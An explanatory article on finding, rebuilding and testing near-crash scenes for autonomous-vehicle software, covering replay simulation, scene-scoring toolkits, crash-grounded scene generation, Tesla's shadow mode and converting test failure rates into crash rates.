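The team first has to check whether a flagged scene is a tracking error. A van can't move a full lane sideways in a tenth of a second, so a track that shows this is wrong. Other drivers' reactions are a useful clue, since people brake for a real van but not for a glitch in its track. An automatic filter that deletes every deceleration above 10 m/s² to remove such errors also deletes crashes, because a car that hits a barrier stops much faster than its brakes could stop it.

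A reviewer then watches the video, if there is one, and notes why the scene was dangerous. If a lorry hid the van until the last moment, a simulation without the lorry would be much too easy.

Next, the team merges duplicates of the same event and groups the scene with similar ones. Forecast errors alone are a poor basis for the groups. For example, a van that cuts in and a van that swerves around debris need different tests, but both could fall into Lyu and colleagues' cluster of abrupt sideways manoeuvres. The team should also record the number of separate events in each group and how many miles of driving the team searched.

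Engineers then rebuild the road and the vehicles in a simulator. Position data doesn't include conditions such as wet asphalt or low sun, so someone has to take these from the video or guess. If the simulator gives the software exact positions, the test bypasses the cameras and can't show whether the vehicle would have overlooked the van. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can make a vehicle look safer or more dangerous than it is.

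One check is to drive the simulated car along its recorded path, which should reproduce the near miss. Stoler and colleagues did this in 100 safety-relevant scenes from Waymo's public data, and the car completed 97 of them. Those recordings come from driving without crashes, so the three failures probably reflect errors in the tracks, the map or the simulation.

The team can now vary the scene. The table shows how hard the car must brake if the van cuts in at different distances and holds its speed.

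| Gap when the van moves over | Braking needed after a 0.5 s delay | After a 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 2.9 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² |
| 12 m | 4.0 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5.3 m/s² | 16 m/s² |
| 6 m | 16 m/s² | Collision before braking starts |

The gaps between 10 and 15 metres make useful tests, because a quick reaction prevents a crash and a slow one may not. At 6 metres, braking alone can't prevent a crash after either delay, so a crash reveals little about the software. A program that searches only for crashes will keep choosing cases like this.

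Finally, the software drives the car, preferably many times, since small differences in timing can change the outcome. Tesla's web page *AI & Robotics* describes adding clips from customers' cars to large suites of test cases. Engineers can rerun these suites after every software change to check that old faults haven't returned.

### Replayed traffic doesn't react

The simplest way to run the test is to let everyone else repeat their recorded movements. This works as long as the software drives much like the recorded driver. Otherwise, the replay can produce crashes that wouldn't happen on a real road.

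Suppose the van signals four seconds before it changes lanes. The software detects the signal and slows the test vehicle from 25 to 17 m/s, braking at 2 m/s². By the time the van moves over, the test vehicle is 16 metres behind its recorded position. In the recording, another car was following 15 metres behind at a steady speed. The replayed car repeats that motion and hits the test vehicle from behind, so the software fails the test even though it drove more cautiously than the human in the recording. A real driver in the following car would have had four seconds to slow down.

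Replay can also hide a fault. If the software drives faster than the recorded driver and is 30 metres further ahead when the van moves over, the van pulls in behind it, and the software passes the test without facing the cut-in.

Engineers can stop a run when the car strays too far from its recorded path, but that discards the runs in which the software behaved differently. They can also replace the recorded drivers with models that react to the car. These models learn mostly from ordinary traffic, so their reactions may be least realistic in an emergency. Running the test with both replayed and reacting traffic is a reasonable compromise, because a failure that occurs in both is more likely to be real.

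In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), showed a rerun and an altered scene. The rerun tested new software on an old case in which a Tesla had come a little too close to a pedestrian, and the new version moved aside earlier. In the altered scene, a neural network generated video in which one car cut across the Tesla's path while the other vehicles moved as before. Elluswamy didn't explain how well the generated traffic reacts when the Tesla does something unexpected.

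### Scoring scenes from three datasets

Teams that combine several collections of recordings have to handle a different format for each one. *SCENARIOCHARACTERIZATION* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that converts recordings to a common format and scores them with the same code. The toolkit builds on *SafeShift*'s danger score and uses measures such as time-to-collision (TTC), headway and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). It also uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating movement from noisy positions, to measure how hard each path is to predict.

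The researchers scored 5,000 scenes from each of the Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan datasets. Most scenes had low scores, and Waymo had the largest share of very high ones. Users can recalibrate the thresholds and weights for each dataset, but scores with different calibrations aren't directly comparable.

Like *SafeShift*'s passive path, the toolkit's probe makes one road user continue at constant speed from a chosen moment. The toolkit tries this with the ego vehicle and then with each other road user, recalculates the danger score between the ego vehicle and the others, and keeps the change that raises the score most. If no change raises it enough, the toolkit reports no critical probe.

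In the cut-in scene, DRAC peaks at 5.3 m/s² in the recording because the driver brakes. If the driver doesn't react, the gap shrinks to 2 metres after one second and DRAC rises to 16. Just before impact it would approach infinity, so Navarro and colleagues cap it at 20. With the cap, a light bump and a violent crash reach the same peak value, because even a bump at 1 m/s reaches 20 once the gap is 2.5 centimetres.

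In one published example from real data, the probe raised the score for a pair of road users by 10.5. The corresponding scores for whole Waymo scenes are mostly below 5, but they are averaged over the road users, so they aren't quite on the same scale.

| Dataset | Length of each scene | Scenes where the strongest probe changed the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9.1 s | 34.4% |
| Argoverse 2 | 11.0 s | 28.3% |
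| nuPlan | 6.0 s | 19.7% |

In another 36% to 40% of scenes, the strongest probe changed a different road user. So more than half the scenes in every dataset would have become more dangerous if one person had failed to react. That is too many for a shortlist, but a team could rank them by how much the score rose. Navarro and colleagues suggest that denser traffic explains Waymo's higher figure. The short nuPlan scenes may also give a road user on a constant-speed path less time to reach another vehicle.

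The researchers haven't yet tested whether driving software fails more often in scenes with a large rise. They also say the toolkit doesn't yet cover noisy or hidden observations, so a tracking error could still produce a high score.

### Using crashes to make harder scenes

Constant speed is only one way a situation can become dangerous, so in *RCG*, Stoler and colleagues used scored Waymo scenes and their collection of filmed crashes to choose more varied dangerous behaviour. They first used the safe, neutral and unsafe labels from *SafeShift*'s scores to train a network to place similar behaviours close together, then refined it with the crashes.

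The method alters a Waymo scene by changing one road user's path. A predictor proposes 32 paths, and the method keeps the six that come closest to the test vehicle's path in earlier attempts, then chooses the one most like known unsafe behaviour. The researchers added this step to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL. The altered road user follows a fixed path in CAT but can adjust to the test vehicle in SEAL.

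Starting from 400 recorded scenes, they trained a simulated driver on the altered scenes, then tested it on two sets of unaltered recordings and five sets of altered ones. The table gives averages over all seven sets.

| Scenes used for training | Completed | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash grounding | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
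| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash grounding | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The reported 9.2% improvement is relative; crash grounding raised the completion rate by 3 to 3.6 percentage points. Nearly all the gain came from drivers leaving the road less often, and crash rates barely changed. On the unaltered hard scenes, crash grounding did not improve SEAL, which stayed at 36.5%. Results also varied by several points between training runs, and these drivers failed far too often to show how the method would affect a commercial vehicle.

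The crash-grounded scenes were harder than the recordings but easier than the original generators' scenes. The simulated drivers completed about 39% of them, compared with 55.5% of ordinary recorded scenes and 32% to 33% of the original generators' scenes. The altered road users' accelerations were also closer to real driving, especially with SEAL. More crashes during training therefore don't necessarily produce a better driver.

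The filmed crashes seem to have helped. Without them, the version based on SEAL completed 38.4% of scenes, slightly less than SEAL alone. This suggests that scored everyday driving wasn't enough to improve on SEAL, although the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

### Tesla's shadow mode

The software under test can also help choose the scenes, as in Tesla's shadow mode. Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018 on a letter from Tesla to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in which Tesla described comparing the behavior of features running in the background of customers' cars with what the drivers do.

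A large difference, like a large residual, is a reason to save the clip. The comparison could even reveal steady tailgating, if the software would have kept a larger gap. But a difference can also be harmless, as when a driver brakes to look for a parking space. And if neither the driver nor the software detects a cyclist, their actions match and the scene isn't flagged.

Not all public descriptions of how Tesla selects data mention this comparison. Liu and Feng cite a patent application as their source for shadow mode, but the European version, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), describes a search for things engineers have already named. Engineers could train a small classifier on 100 to 1,000 examples of, say, tyres lying on the road, and send it to customers' cars. The classifier scores information the driving network has already extracted from the camera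 images. If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the data, and a person may check it.

The classifier can run while a human drives. Engineers can also require other conditions, such as braking, a large steering angle or the driver having just switched off the automated system. The patent doesn't describe comparing the driver's actions with what the software would have done.

Elluswamy said in 2025 that Tesla selects data with explicit triggers and small networks, but also by comparing "what the model predicted versus what actually happened". The comparison is close to scoring by prediction error, although Elluswamy didn't specify whether the predictions concern the driver's actions, other road users or both. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes an earlier process in which Tesla ran models in the background, turned wrong predictions into new tests, added similar examples to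 the training data and retrained. Tesla went through this loop seven times to build a dataset of a million ten-second videos.

None of these descriptions gives the threshold for a disagreement, the share of saved clips that people consider dangerous, or how many dangerous moments the system misses, so outsiders can't tell whether shadow mode finds near-crashes better than a simple braking trigger.

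### Why a failure rate isn't a crash rate

Suppose the software crashes in 34 of 1,000 tests based on selected scenes. This doesn't mean it would crash on 3.4% of trips, or at any particular rate per mile, because the team chose the scenes for being dangerous. To estimate a crash rate, the team has to weight each kind of scene by how often it occurs:

$$\text{crashes per million miles} = \sum_i \lambda_i q_i$$

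Here $\lambda_i$ is the number of times scene type $i$ occurs per million miles, and $q_i$ is the share of those scenes in which the vehicle crashes. The numbers below are invented.

| Kind of scene | Tests | Crashes | Crash share | Occurrences per million miles | Expected crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 400 | 4 | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Hard braking ahead | 500 | 10 | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
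| Pedestrian steps out | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% | | 0.5 |

The estimate is one crash every two million miles. If the team doubled the number of pedestrian tests and 20% of them still ended in a crash, the overall failure rate would rise to 4.9%, but this estimate wouldn't change.

The frequencies are the hardest numbers to estimate. Suppose the figure of 0.5 for pedestrians comes from one event in two million miles of recordings. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency then runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. Even if every other number were exact, the total could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.96 crashes per million miles. If the frequency is unknown, the tests show that the vehicle handles pedestrians badly but not how much this adds to its crash rate.

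Missed scenes also make the total too low. If the search found only half of the close cut-ins, their true frequency is 40 per million miles, and the total rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The tested scenes must resemble the ones the team counted, because a crash share measured on the ten worst cut-ins is too high for cut-ins in general.

A vehicle can fail a test without crashing. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence page supporting its application for European approval, reports a 98.9% pass rate in 6,974 roundabout tests of its supervised driving system. That implies about 77 failures, but Tesla reports no safety-critical events in these tests.

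Crash rates from real driving don't need the reweighting that artificial tests do, but differences in driving conditions can still skew comparisons between them. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers tend to switch the system on when driving is easy, part of the difference comes from where and when they use it.

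### What recordings can't contain

The sum above also leaves out every kind of scene that nobody has recorded. If a danger never appears in a million hours of recorded driving, it could still occur as often as once every 330,000 hours (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving eight hours a day, would encounter it about every four days. Simulation can supply some of the missing scenes, but only if somebody thinks of them or a program happens to generate them.

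Recordings of human driving also can't show the mistakes that only an autonomous vehicle would make. Suppose the software mistakes a bridge's shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard on a freeway. In the recording, a human drives through the shadow and nothing happens, so forecast errors are small and no gap is unusually short. A search for dangerous scenes would rank this one near the bottom, even though the software could cause a rear-end crash there. Teams therefore need to test the software on randomly chosen ordinary scenes as well.

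Shadow mode might show that the software would have braked, but it can't show how the driver behind would have responded. It can also miss errors that build up over time. If the software steered slightly to one side, the car might drift 10 centimetres in the first second and a metre after ten. In shadow mode, the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software never has to correct for its own steering. Elluswamy similarly says that a model can look excellent when engineers compare its outputs with recorded driving and still drive badly. Finding these failures requires letting the software control a vehicle, either in a simulator or on a road with a person ready to take over.
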